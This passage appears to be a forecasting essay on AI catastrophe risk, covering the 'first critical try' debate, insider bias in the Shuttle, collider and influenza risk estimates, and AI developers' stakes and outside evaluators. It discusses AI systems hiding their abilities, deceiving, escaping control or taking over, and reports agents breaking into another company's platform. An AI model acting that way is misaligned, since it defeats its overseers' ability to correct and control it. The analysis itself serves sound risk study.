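The correct forecasts about GDP and jobs fit a broader argument. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly, but think the pace of its effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change. For example, AI may well find new drugs faster, but each drug must still go through clinical trials, which take years. Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* had already argued that in fields where mistakes are dangerous, the use of AI lags decades behind its invention.

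Kapoor and colleagues also question how general the recent progress is. They see a "growing chasm" between tasks whose answers are easy to check, where AI has advanced very fast, and open-ended tasks. When they had leading AI agents write research papers, expert reviewers clearly rejected the results. The gap may be narrowing for some parts of research. In the tests by Jaffe and Sherburn, Claude Opus 5.5 chose experiments that used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as those chosen by the best of 24 recruited experts on each task, although a separate coding agent ran the experiments.

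How much institutions can slow a catastrophe depends on how it would happen. A new drug takes years because companies, doctors and regulators all have to agree that it works. Someone using AI to make a pathogen needs no such agreement, and neither does an AI system that has escaped its developer's control. Slow adoption does help against catastrophes that could happen only once AI runs power grids, armies or large parts of the economy. It also gives people time to find faults while AI is doing less important work.

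The argument should therefore lower an estimate for 2030 more than one for 2100, because by then even slow institutions would have had more than seventy years to hand over important work to AI. It should also have little effect on the estimate of someone who is mostly worried about engineered diseases or a sudden escape, unless they think those too would require a slow human step, such as obtaining laboratory equipment.

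### The first try that has to succeed

Learning from failure also requires surviving it. In *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, Yudkowsky (2026) argues that humanity gets one attempt at superintelligence, because a bad enough failure would leave nobody to try again. He compares this with founding a shoe company. The founder can redesign the shoe many times, but the company fails if the money runs out before the shoe is good enough.

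His main examples are space probes, which nobody can reach to repair by hand. The designers of the Viking 1 lander had foreseen that it might need repair and had provided a way to do it from Earth. In November 1982, when the lander had been on Mars for six years, NASA sent it new software to protect its ageing battery. The update overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, and this disabled the repair method itself because the lander could no longer receive a correction.

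Yudkowsky uses a second probe, Mars Observer, to show the limits of testing. NASA had spent $813 million on the mission when it lost contact with the probe in 1993, three days before it was due to enter Mars orbit. The best explanation is that fuel and oxidiser vapour leaked past a valve during the eleven-month flight, built up in the pipes and exploded when the engine restarted. NASA understood the physics and could test parts in a vacuum chamber, but no test on Earth reproduced eleven months of slow leakage in zero gravity.

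He thinks AI developers are in a much worse position. They can experiment safely only on systems too weak to kill everyone, and this weakness may affect how the systems behave. A weak system that reasons correctly will conclude that it could not overpower people, while a strong one may conclude that it could, so tests of the weak system may not show whether the strong one can be trusted. He adds that the Chernobyl engineers at least had a written theory of why their reactor would not explode, whereas AI developers understand their systems far less well.

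*The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, from the online material for a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, describes a reactor experiment that ended better. In 1942, Enrico Fermi's team stacked uranium and graphite under a university sports stand in Chicago. The pile's behavior depended on how many new fissions each fission caused on average. Below 1, the pile stays warm, and above 1, its activity grows exponentially. Fermi took the pile to 1.0006 and let the activity double every two minutes for 28 minutes, multiplying it by about 16,000, before shutting the pile down. If he had gone roughly 0.65% past the threshold, the growth would have been too fast for anyone to stop. Someone who knew only how smaller piles behaved would have expected the activity to level off.

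This example also supports people who expect to learn from weaker systems. Before building the full pile, Fermi's group built about thirty smaller ones that could not sustain a reaction. In a pile below the threshold, the number of neutrons is proportional to 1/(1 − *k*), where *k* is the quantity that has to reach 1 for the reaction to sustain itself. As the team added layers, they could plot the inverse of their neutron count, which fell towards zero, and predict the layer at which the pile would become critical. They could use harmless experiments to predict where the danger would begin because they had a theory that covered both sides of the threshold. Yudkowsky thinks AI researchers lack such a theory.

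### How much carries over from weaker systems

Yudkowsky's critics mostly accept that there will be an attempt that has to succeed. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano (2022) agrees, but says Yudkowsky often goes from this to the claim that nothing can be learned beforehand. Yudkowsky replies in the 2026 essay that he has never claimed this. NASA learned a great deal from its earlier probes, but not enough to prevent the loss of Mars Observer.

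Carlsmith (2024), in *On first critical tries in AI alignment*, separates the number of attempts from the chance of failure. Someone sipping from a new bottle of water has only one attempt at not dying of poison, but nobody worries because bottled water is hardly ever poisoned. People also sometimes get difficult things right the first time, as they did when they landed on the Moon after practising in less dangerous but similar enough conditions. So having only one attempt should not by itself raise an estimate. It removes one way of recovering from failure, and how much that matters depends on how likely failure was.

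Carlsmith says the first critical try begins when some AI could take over if it chose to, so that safety depends on its motives. The last inability argument no longer holds at that point, and he warns that people may not notice when they reach it. He also thinks they might be able to postpone it. If power stays spread out and defences keep improving, no single system may ever be able to defeat everyone else. It would be harder to prevent a group of systems from being able to do so together, since people would probably need some AI systems to guard against others. If many systems seized power separately over a long period, people would have more chances to notice and correct the early cases.

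Christiano expects much of what people learn from weaker AI systems to apply to stronger ones. Developers train models continuously as capability rises, so he doesn't expect a single enormous jump. A system that hid its abilities until the right moment would do badly in training that rewards impressive work, so people should see slightly weaker versions of a dangerous ability first. Researchers can also deliberately study deception before any system is good at it. Samuel Marks similarly wrote in 2022 that AI systems may try to deceive people before they can do it competently.

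Developers sometimes change course before a disaster. In October 2026, three months after its agents broke into another company's platform, OpenAI said it would no longer train its models on the live internet because of "significant risks", according to a TechCrunch report quoted in AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026). Christiano is less hopeful that this will happen reliably, because companies can build valuable products without solving alignment, so nothing forces them to solve it in time. He thinks this makes the scientific problem only somewhat harder but the institutional one vastly harder. The unused warning from Davis-Besse suggests he is right to separate the two.

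In a reply to Yudkowsky's essay, Marks restated his view that each level of capability brings some probability of an irrecoverable catastrophe, and that work with weaker systems can substantially reduce that probability. He thinks the benefit depends on how long people have with the weaker systems, how well they use the time and how similar those systems are to the stronger ones. He agrees with another commenter that his dispute with Yudkowsky is quantitative and that the essay doesn't help settle it.

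This description seems right. Suppose that a system at a dangerous level would have a 50% chance of causing a catastrophe if nobody prepared, and that some share of this risk comes from problems that weaker systems also have and that developers fix in time. In the last column, humanity has to pass five such levels, each with the same remaining risk.

| Share of the risk that earlier work removes | Risk at one level | Risk over five levels |
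|---|---|---|
| 10% | 45% | 95% |
| 50% | 25% | 76% |
| 90% | 5% | 23% |
| 99% | 0.5% | 2.5% |

The 50% and the five levels are invented, and people who pass one level should be better prepared for the next. But the table shows how two people could agree about everything else, including the single attempt, and still have estimates as far apart as 95% and 2.5%. Even learning a lot from weaker systems may not be enough, since removing nine tenths of the risk at every level still leaves nearly a one in four chance of catastrophe.

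Neither side's forecasting record settles the question. In the discussion of *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026*, one commenter thinks Christiano's predictions have been somewhat better than Yudkowsky's, though the gap is not huge and Christiano lost a bet about the International Mathematical Olympiad. The commenter also reports that Christiano now gives only a 40% chance to a slow takeoff, which he defines as the world economy doubling over four years before it first doubles in one year. A faster takeoff would leave less time with each generation of systems, weakening one of the three things Marks thinks the benefit depends on.

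Developers could test part of this dispute by writing down, before they train a new model, which of the current model's faults they expect it to share, which repairs they expect to keep working and which new faults they expect to see. They could later publish how many of these predictions came true. A poor score would be a strong reason to distrust safety arguments based on older models. A good score would be weaker evidence for trusting them, because every model compared would still be too weak to take over, and Yudkowsky expects the important differences to appear only in a model strong enough to do so.

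## Financial stakes and pressure inside institutions

A developer that published such predictions would still be assessing its own work. Most of the people who estimated the earlier risks were also assessing their own work, because few outsiders understood the technology well enough to do it. Money can bias such a judgment if the person or their employer earns more when the technology goes ahead. People who have spent years on a project and believe in it can be biased even if they don't profit from it. A launch date can also bias their judgment, as can the belief that a rival is about to get there first.

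| Case | Money | Career or mission | Schedule or race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb | Little | Winning the war | Strong: a supposed race with Germany |
| Recombinant DNA | Little until 1976, when Genentech, the first big company to use the technique, began | Biologists wanted to do the experiments | Some rivalry between laboratories |
| Nuclear reactors | Manufacturers and power companies | Until 1975, one US agency both promoted and regulated nuclear power | Moderate |
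| Space Shuttle | NASA's budget and its contractors' fees | NASA's reputation | Strong: a promised launch rate |
| Colliders | Public funding, no profit | Strong: physicists reviewed their own field | A start-up date |
| Enhanced influenza | Research grants | Strong: a virologist assessed his own laboratory | Weak |
| AI | Very large | Strong | Strong: rival companies and countries |

The biologists working on recombinant DNA raised the alarm about their own experiments and stopped them before anyone had much money at stake. In the Shuttle, collider and influenza cases, the people closest to the project gave the most reassuring account of its risks.

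### The Shuttle estimates

On 28 January 1986 the Space Shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven crew members. Hot gas had leaked past the O-rings, the rubber-like seals in the joints of a booster rocket. *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, the physicist Richard Feynman's appendix to the official accident report, reports that NASA's working engineers put the chance of losing a Shuttle and its crew at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. At the managers' rate, NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

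NASA lost two space shuttles in 135 flights. If the managers' estimate of the risk per flight had been right, the chance of losing at least two would have been about one in a million. Under the engineers' estimate, it would have been about 39%.

The managers' figure did not come from the flight record. A range safety officer had counted nearly 2,900 flights of earlier solid-fuel rockets, and 121 had failed, about 1 in 25. Each Shuttle used two such rockets. Feynman thought special care might get the failure rate for each one below 1 in 100, but probably not to 1 in 1,000. NASA officials argued that because the Shuttle carried people, its probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Jones's *The Challenger tragedy was caused by an Apollo mistake, terminating risk analysis* describes how an earlier study found a failure rate of about 1 in 40 for such boosters, and NASA then "decided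 to assume" 1 in 1,000 or even 1 in 10,000.

Estimates of the chance that the Shuttle's main engines would fail varied in a similar way. Engineers at Rocketdyne, which made the engines, said 1 in 10,000. NASA's own engineers at the Marshall center said 1 in 300, their managers said 1 in 100,000, and an independent engineer who consulted for NASA said 1 or 2 in 100. So the manufacturer's engineers, like NASA's managers, gave lower figures than the other engineers. But the consultant's estimate may have been too high. No Shuttle was lost to a main engine failure in 135 flights, and at his rates the chance of having no such loss was between 7% and 26%.

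Years later, NASA recalculated the risk of the early Shuttle flights using what it had learned since. Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett (2014), in *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*, report a risk of 1 in 12 for the first flight. A newspaper report quoted by Westgard (2011), in *Re-assessing Risk Assessment*, gives 1 in 9 for each of the first nine flights and 1 in 10 for each of the next sixteen, the last of which was Challenger's. At those rates, NASA should have expected to lose two or three Shuttles in 25 flights, and it lost one. NASA was only moderately lucky, since the chance of losing at most one was about 25%.

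The recalculation helps separate bias from ignorance. Benjamin and colleagues estimate that even a detailed analysis just before the Challenger flight would have underestimated the risk by about a factor of five, because some dangers were unknown or poorly understood. That analysis would have put the risk at roughly 1 in 50. The engineers' estimate was within a factor of two of that figure, but the managers' was 2,000 times lower than it, and missing knowledge about the hardware can't explain so large a gap.

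Feynman offered two explanations for the managers' confidence. They may have wanted to assure the government of success so that it would keep funding them, or they may have sincerely believed the figure because they communicated so badly with their engineers. He also blamed the schedule. When engineers could not meet the original safety criteria in time, NASA changed the criteria, usually with an argument that sounded logical. For example, it had originally required two sample engines to run without failure for twice the time it would allow in service. After fuel pump blades cracked, it ended up allowing blades to run for 1,375 seconds at full power, the same running time at which inspectors had found the earliest cracks.

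### How warning signs became routine

The official commission on the Challenger accident suggested that managers had knowingly taken a chance to launch on time. The sociologist Diane Vaughan started from the same view but abandoned it after reading NASA's records, as she describes in *Theorizing disaster* (2004). She found that actions the commission had called rule violations had followed NASA's rules. For instance, the commission thought a "waiver" of a launch constraint meant that managers had ignored the constraint, but a waiver was a signed document recording an extra review.

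When O-rings came back damaged from a flight, engineers first treated the damage as a sign of danger, then analysed it and reclassified it as an "acceptable risk". If the next flight went well, that amount of damage became the precedent, and over the years they accepted more and more damage. Vaughan calls this the normalization of deviance. Managers and engineers made these decisions together, and the engineers who opposed the Challenger launch had written the earlier risk assessments.

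In her account, money and the schedule still mattered, but by shaping what seemed important. One manager told her that he spent far more time on the boosters' parachutes than on the O-rings. A booster that sank was expensive to replace, whereas "we were just eroding O-rings". The safety reviews did not correct this. Thick packages of charts and day-long arguments had shrunk to two pages and ten minutes by the time they reached the top. Outside safety regulators visited only occasionally and learned of a problem only if NASA's engineers had called it serious.

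If Feynman is right, an outsider could have learned the true risk by asking the engineers in private. On Vaughan's account, though, the engineers would also have called the O-rings an acceptable risk, at least until the night before the launch. The evidence partly supports both accounts. The engineers' overall estimate was far better than the managers', but NASA's recalculation suggests that it was still about ten times too low.

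Feynman found one group at NASA that had not fooled itself. A separate team tested the Shuttle's flight software the way a demanding customer would, and treated any error as very serious. They worked for the same agency under the same launch schedule, so such pressure doesn't have to distort a judgment if someone else has the job of proving it wrong.

Insiders have also been too pessimistic. According to Jones, a NASA analysis during the Apollo programme put the chance of success at less than 5%, and the agency's administrator stopped such work because "the numbers could do irreparable harm". Six of the seven attempts to land on the Moon succeeded. If each attempt had a 5% chance, the odds against that result would have been about ten million to one. Jones thinks Apollo's engineers were unusually careful because they knew the danger, and that dropping the analysis led NASA to accept a much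 more dangerous design for the Shuttle.

*Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin, 2011) found that the Shuttle's risk hardly fell over its first 25 flights and dropped substantially only after significant events such as the two accidents. NASA had grown more confident after a run of successful flights, even though the vehicle was not much safer.

### The physicists' review of their own collider

The physicists who reviewed the safety of Brookhaven's collider had a stake in their own research, though nobody expected to get rich from colliding gold nuclei. In *The Black Hole Case*, a legal analysis of the collider disputes, Johnson (2009) reports that three of the four reviewers planned to work on experiments there and later did. Three theorists at CERN, which was planning a similar experiment, wrote the other main safety paper.

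In the first version of their paper, the Brookhaven reviewers used the survival of the Moon to derive several upper bounds on the risk of a strangelet disaster. The weakest was 1 in 5,000 over ten years. Kent recounts that they called even this "a comfortable margin of error". With a world population of six billion, a risk that high would have meant 1.2 million expected deaths. After Kent objected, they withdrew the phrase and said they were not trying to decide what risk was acceptable. They also refined their calculation, which lowered the bounds about tenfold.

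The CERN theorists made a similar mistake when they wrote that it was safe to run the collider for 500 million years. Their bound on the risk of destroying the Earth was 2 in 100 million for every ten years of operation, which allows for one expected destruction over 500 million years. Kent reports that the leader of the CERN panel called it "absurd" to multiply the bound by the world's population.

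These errors left the theoretical arguments against dangerous strangelets intact. Kent objected that physicists and administrators had used their own idea of "safe". He noted that British guidelines for nuclear waste did not accept a risk above one in a million per year of killing about five people. Applied to the whole population, the same standard would require a risk well below 1 in 10¹⁵ per year. The bound that the reviewers called comfortable was 20 billion times higher. Kent's standard is open to dispute, partly because it leaves out the benefits of the research, but few people would have called a risk of 1 in 5,000 comfortable.

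The correction came too late to affect the decision. Kent understood that the US government had approved the collider on the basis of the first version, and he knew of no attempt to seek approval again. In October 2002 Brookhaven's website still directed readers to the first version.

Johnson explains why physicists with doubts might keep quiet. Someone who warns of a disaster that doesn't happen is ridiculed. If the disaster does happen, nobody survives to acknowledge that the warning was right, and if the warning shuts down the collider, nobody will know whether it was right. Physicists also feared for their funding. Michelangelo Mangano, who co-wrote the main paper on black hole safety, said that most of CERN's member governments were "desperately waiting for the right opportunity to shut down the place". Johnson recommends that courts examine such conflicts of interest, although he thinks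 the chance of a disaster was very slight. He also quotes the physicist Francesco Calogero, who proposed that one team assess the danger as objectively as possible while another tries to prove that the experiment is dangerous.

### The influenza estimates

In 2011 the virologist Ron Fouchier announced that his laboratory in Rotterdam had altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. He and his critics later estimated how often such a laboratory would start a pandemic, and their estimates differed by a factor of millions.

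Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby estimate that each laboratory has a 0.01% to 0.1% chance per year of starting a pandemic, which would kill between 2 million and 1.4 billion people. *Gain-of-Function Research*, an ethical analysis, contrasts these figures with Fouchier's estimate of one pandemic every 33 billion years. In *Comments on Fouchier's Calculation of Risk and Elapsed Time*, Klotz (2015) gives both sides' estimates of the chance that a worker catches the virus. Dividing each side's pandemic estimate by its infection estimate shows roughly what it must have assumed about the chance that an infected worker starts a pandemic.

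| Step | Critics | Fouchier |
|---|---|---|
| A worker catches the virus, per laboratory per year | 2 in 1,000 | 1 in a million |
| The infection starts a pandemic (implied) | 5% to 50% | About 1 in 33,000 |
| A pandemic starts, per laboratory per year | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 33 billion |

The critics' infection rate came from US government statistics on laboratories at the second-highest biosafety level. Fouchier (2015) argued in *Studies on influenza virus transmission between ferrets* that his laboratory was much safer than those. His staff did every experiment inside closed cabinets, wore masks and protective suits, handled animals in pairs and were all vaccinated against H5N1. When Klotz objected, Fouchier (2015) replied in *Reply to "Comments on Fouchier's calculation of risk and elapsed time"* that Klotz had given no scientific basis for adjusting the numbers to allow for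 such measures.

That objection to using an average is fair, but it also applies to Fouchier's own figure. Lipsitch and Inglesby (2015), in *Reply to "Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets"*, cite a standard statistical rule. If nobody has caught an infection in a given number of laboratory-years, the true rate could still be as high as 3 divided by that number. To demonstrate a rate of one in a million from experience alone, laboratories like Fouchier's would need three million laboratory-years without an infection. They would also need to detect every infection, and Lipsitch and Inglesby say under-reporting is the norm internationally. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Human error in high-biocontainment labs* (2019) adds that Fouchier mostly discussed mechanical systems, whereas human error accounts for a high share of incidents.

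*Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* reports a later assessment by Gryphon Scientific, a consulting firm, which put the chance of an accidental pandemic from all such research in the United States at 0.002% to 0.1% per year. If the country had a hundred laboratories, each as safe as Fouchier said his was, the total would be about 3 in a billion per year, thousands of times lower than the bottom of Gryphon's range. The critics gave a similar range for a single laboratory, so their estimate may have been too high, but it differed from Gryphon's by a much smaller factor than Fouchier's did. The critics also had a stake, since they had publicly opposed the experiments.

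No pandemic is known to have come from this research, but that does little to settle the dispute. *Modeling the effects of routine screening for accidental lab-acquired infections* cites a count of 14 laboratories doing such work in 2017. Even at the critics' rates, that many laboratories would have only a 1% to 13% chance of starting a pandemic in ten years.

### A race that wasn't there

Many physicists joined the atomic bomb project because they feared Germany would build the weapon first. By the end of 1944, an Allied intelligence mission had found papers showing that the Germans were far from building a bomb. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left when he learned this, but almost everyone else stayed, and the first test took place two months after Germany surrendered.

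The calculation about igniting the atmosphere was still correct. A supposed race is more likely to change how much risk people will accept than to make their calculations wrong, though it also gives them less time to check their work. Compton reportedly thought a risk of about three in a million was tolerable in wartime. AI companies often say they have to keep up with their rivals. They may be right, but the bomb project shows that people can be wrong about a rival for years and carry on after they find out.

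### What AI developers have at stake

Anthropic had revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (November 2026). It also disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure, which equals about thirteen years of revenue at the third quarter's rate. The company has to grow a great deal to meet them, and a safety finding that held back a new model would make that harder. Unlike Brookhaven's physicists, many of Anthropic's staff also own shares in their employer.

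Staff who raise concerns may also risk their jobs. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, October 2026) gives both accounts. OpenAI said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information, which it called a "breach of trust". The three disputed that and accused the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was his job. OpenAI said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

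Outsiders can't tell from these statements who is right. The three also wrote that they feared OpenAI's communication about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety. That could happen even if OpenAI's account is accurate, because colleagues who are unsure what is allowed have a reason to be overly cautious. Silence from the remaining staff would then be weaker evidence that nothing is wrong.

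Outside evaluators are a partial remedy. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic said it had given six METR staff access much like an employee's, and compared them to the examiners whom regulators place inside banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. All four publish independently, but each works within an agreed scope, and OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

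METR's arrangement with Anthropic is much better than what NASA's outside regulators had, because METR's staff don't have to wait for an engineer to report a problem. But METR has less power than bank examiners, who work for a government that can order a bank to change what it does. METR is inside Anthropic with the company's consent, and a critical report doesn't oblige Anthropic to do anything.

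### Why AI insiders give high figures

NASA's managers, Brookhaven's reviewers and Fouchier all saw less danger than their critics did, whereas many AI insiders see more danger than superforecasters do. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance of extinction at 10% or more, while the median superforecaster in 2022 put it at 0.38% by 2100.

This is partly because these people were judging different things. NASA's managers were estimating the risk of a vehicle they were about to launch. Hubinger's figure covers AI over the next decade, including systems that don't exist yet and that another company might build. He is far less worried about current models, as Anthropic was about Claude Opus 4. When AI developers judge the product they are selling, they sound much more like the insiders in the earlier cases.

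Insiders' high risk estimates for future systems have several possible explanations. Insiders may have better information than outsiders, or people who already feared AI may have been more likely to join the field. Companies may talk up the danger to advertise how powerful their products are, or insiders may be saying openly what people in other fields kept to themselves. These explanations lead to different predictions about people outside the companies and about what companies say about their current models.

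| Explanation | Staff who leave | Academics without shares | Companies on their current models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better information | Stay worried | Less worried, until they see the same evidence | Worried, if the evidence concerns those models |
| Selection of believers | Stay worried, as they were before joining | Less worried, unless they chose to study the danger | No clear prediction |
| Advertising of power | Less worried once they stop gaining from it | Much less worried | Present them as dangerous |
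| Candour | Say the same, or more | About as worried | Calmer than their staff are about the future |

Several people who left AI companies have stayed worried. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, left Google in 2023 and said in 2024 that AI had a 10% to 20% chance of causing human extinction within thirty years. The New York Times reported in June 2024 that Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI that year, put the chance that AI would destroy or catastrophically harm humanity at 70%. He had refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although he expected to lose shares worth most of his family's wealth. Someone who was only advertising OpenAI's products is unlikely to have done this. But worried people are more likely to resign over safety, and people who leave for a better salary don't make the news, so these examples can't show what former staff think on average.

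Academics' estimates are stronger evidence against the advertising explanation. The 2023 survey of AI researchers, whose median estimate was 5% for extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, included many people at universities. Few of them would have become much richer by making a company's product sound powerful. They could still have benefited, though, because grants and attention go to fields that seem important.

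Companies' statements about their current models are also mostly evidence against the idea that their risk warnings are advertising. The one partial exception is Anthropic's admission that it could not rule out Claude Opus 4 helping people to make biological weapons, which made the model sound powerful. But the stricter safeguards that came with it cost money and can annoy customers, so it would be an expensive form of advertising.

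Better information probably explains some of the gap. Benjamin Todd found that company leaders and AI experts have predicted recent progress better than superforecasters. But different expectations about progress explained little of the disagreement in the 2022 tournament. Although insiders learn early how capable the next model is, nobody has yet observed whether a far more capable model would try to take control.

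Selection fits the evidence well. Anthropic's founders said from the start that they were worried about advanced AI, so people who shared this worry had more reason to apply. A sense of mission can work alongside selection. Someone who believes that AI is very dangerous can conclude that careful people should build it before careless ones do, much as some physicists reasoned about Germany and the bomb, and their high estimate of the risk then helps justify the job. Companies could test the selection explanation by asking new staff for an estimate in their first week and again a few years later. If selection is the main cause, the estimates should start high and change little.

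Candour also seems to be part of the explanation. Calogero, the physicist who criticised the collider reviews, thanked several colleagues without naming them, so that nobody would link them to his views. Hubinger published his estimate under his own name and kept his job. The biologists of the 1970s were just as open, so AI insiders aren't the first to warn about their own work. On this evidence, selection and candour probably explain most of the gap, better information explains some of it, and advertising explains very little.

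### How much to discount

A developer's assurance that a system is safe is useful only to the extent that the developer would have said something else if the system were dangerous. Suppose a new model has a 10% chance of having a dangerous fault, and the developer would call a model without the fault safe 95% of the time. The value of the assurance then depends on how often the developer would also call a faulty model safe.

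| Chance that the developer calls a faulty model safe | Chance of a fault after the developer says it is safe |
|---|---|
| 90% | 9.5% |
| 50% | 5.5% |
| 10% | 1.2% |

NASA's managers before the Challenger disaster belong near the top row, because they would have called almost any Shuttle safe. A developer with a launch date and no outside check belongs there too. Evaluators who can examine everything and publish what they find should move a developer towards the bottom row. Given METR's current access, Anthropic probably belongs somewhere in between. OpenAI's evaluators will help less if the agreed scope leaves out the systems that matter most.

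Forecasters should discount a very small probability from a developer more heavily than a general assurance. The managers' figure for the Shuttle was 2,000 times lower than a competent analysis would have given, and Fouchier's was thousands of times below an outside firm's range, even on generous assumptions. These are well-known disputes, so the typical error is probably smaller. But if an AI company puts the risk from a model at one in a million and nobody outside can check its reasoning, a forecaster should treat the figure only as evidence that the company thinks the risk is small, and keep her earlier estimate, perhaps lowered a little.

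Warnings about future AI systems should be discounted more than warnings about products already on sale. A developer that warns about a product it is selling risks losing customers, so people should take the warning at close to face value. Warnings about future systems put much less revenue at risk, and many insiders would give them even if the danger were small, because people who already worry about AI are more likely to join the field.

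Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 10% chance that advanced AI is the kind of technology that could kill everyone. If it is, she puts the chance of extinction by 2100 at 10%, and if it isn't, at practically zero, so her overall estimate is 1%. If insiders would be one and a half times as likely to sound this worried in the first case as in the second, hearing them should raise her estimate to about 1.4%. If they would be three times as likely, it should rise to 2.5%. She should not repeat the update for each of ten worried insiders at the same company, because they have mostly read the same arguments and may have taken the job for the same reason.
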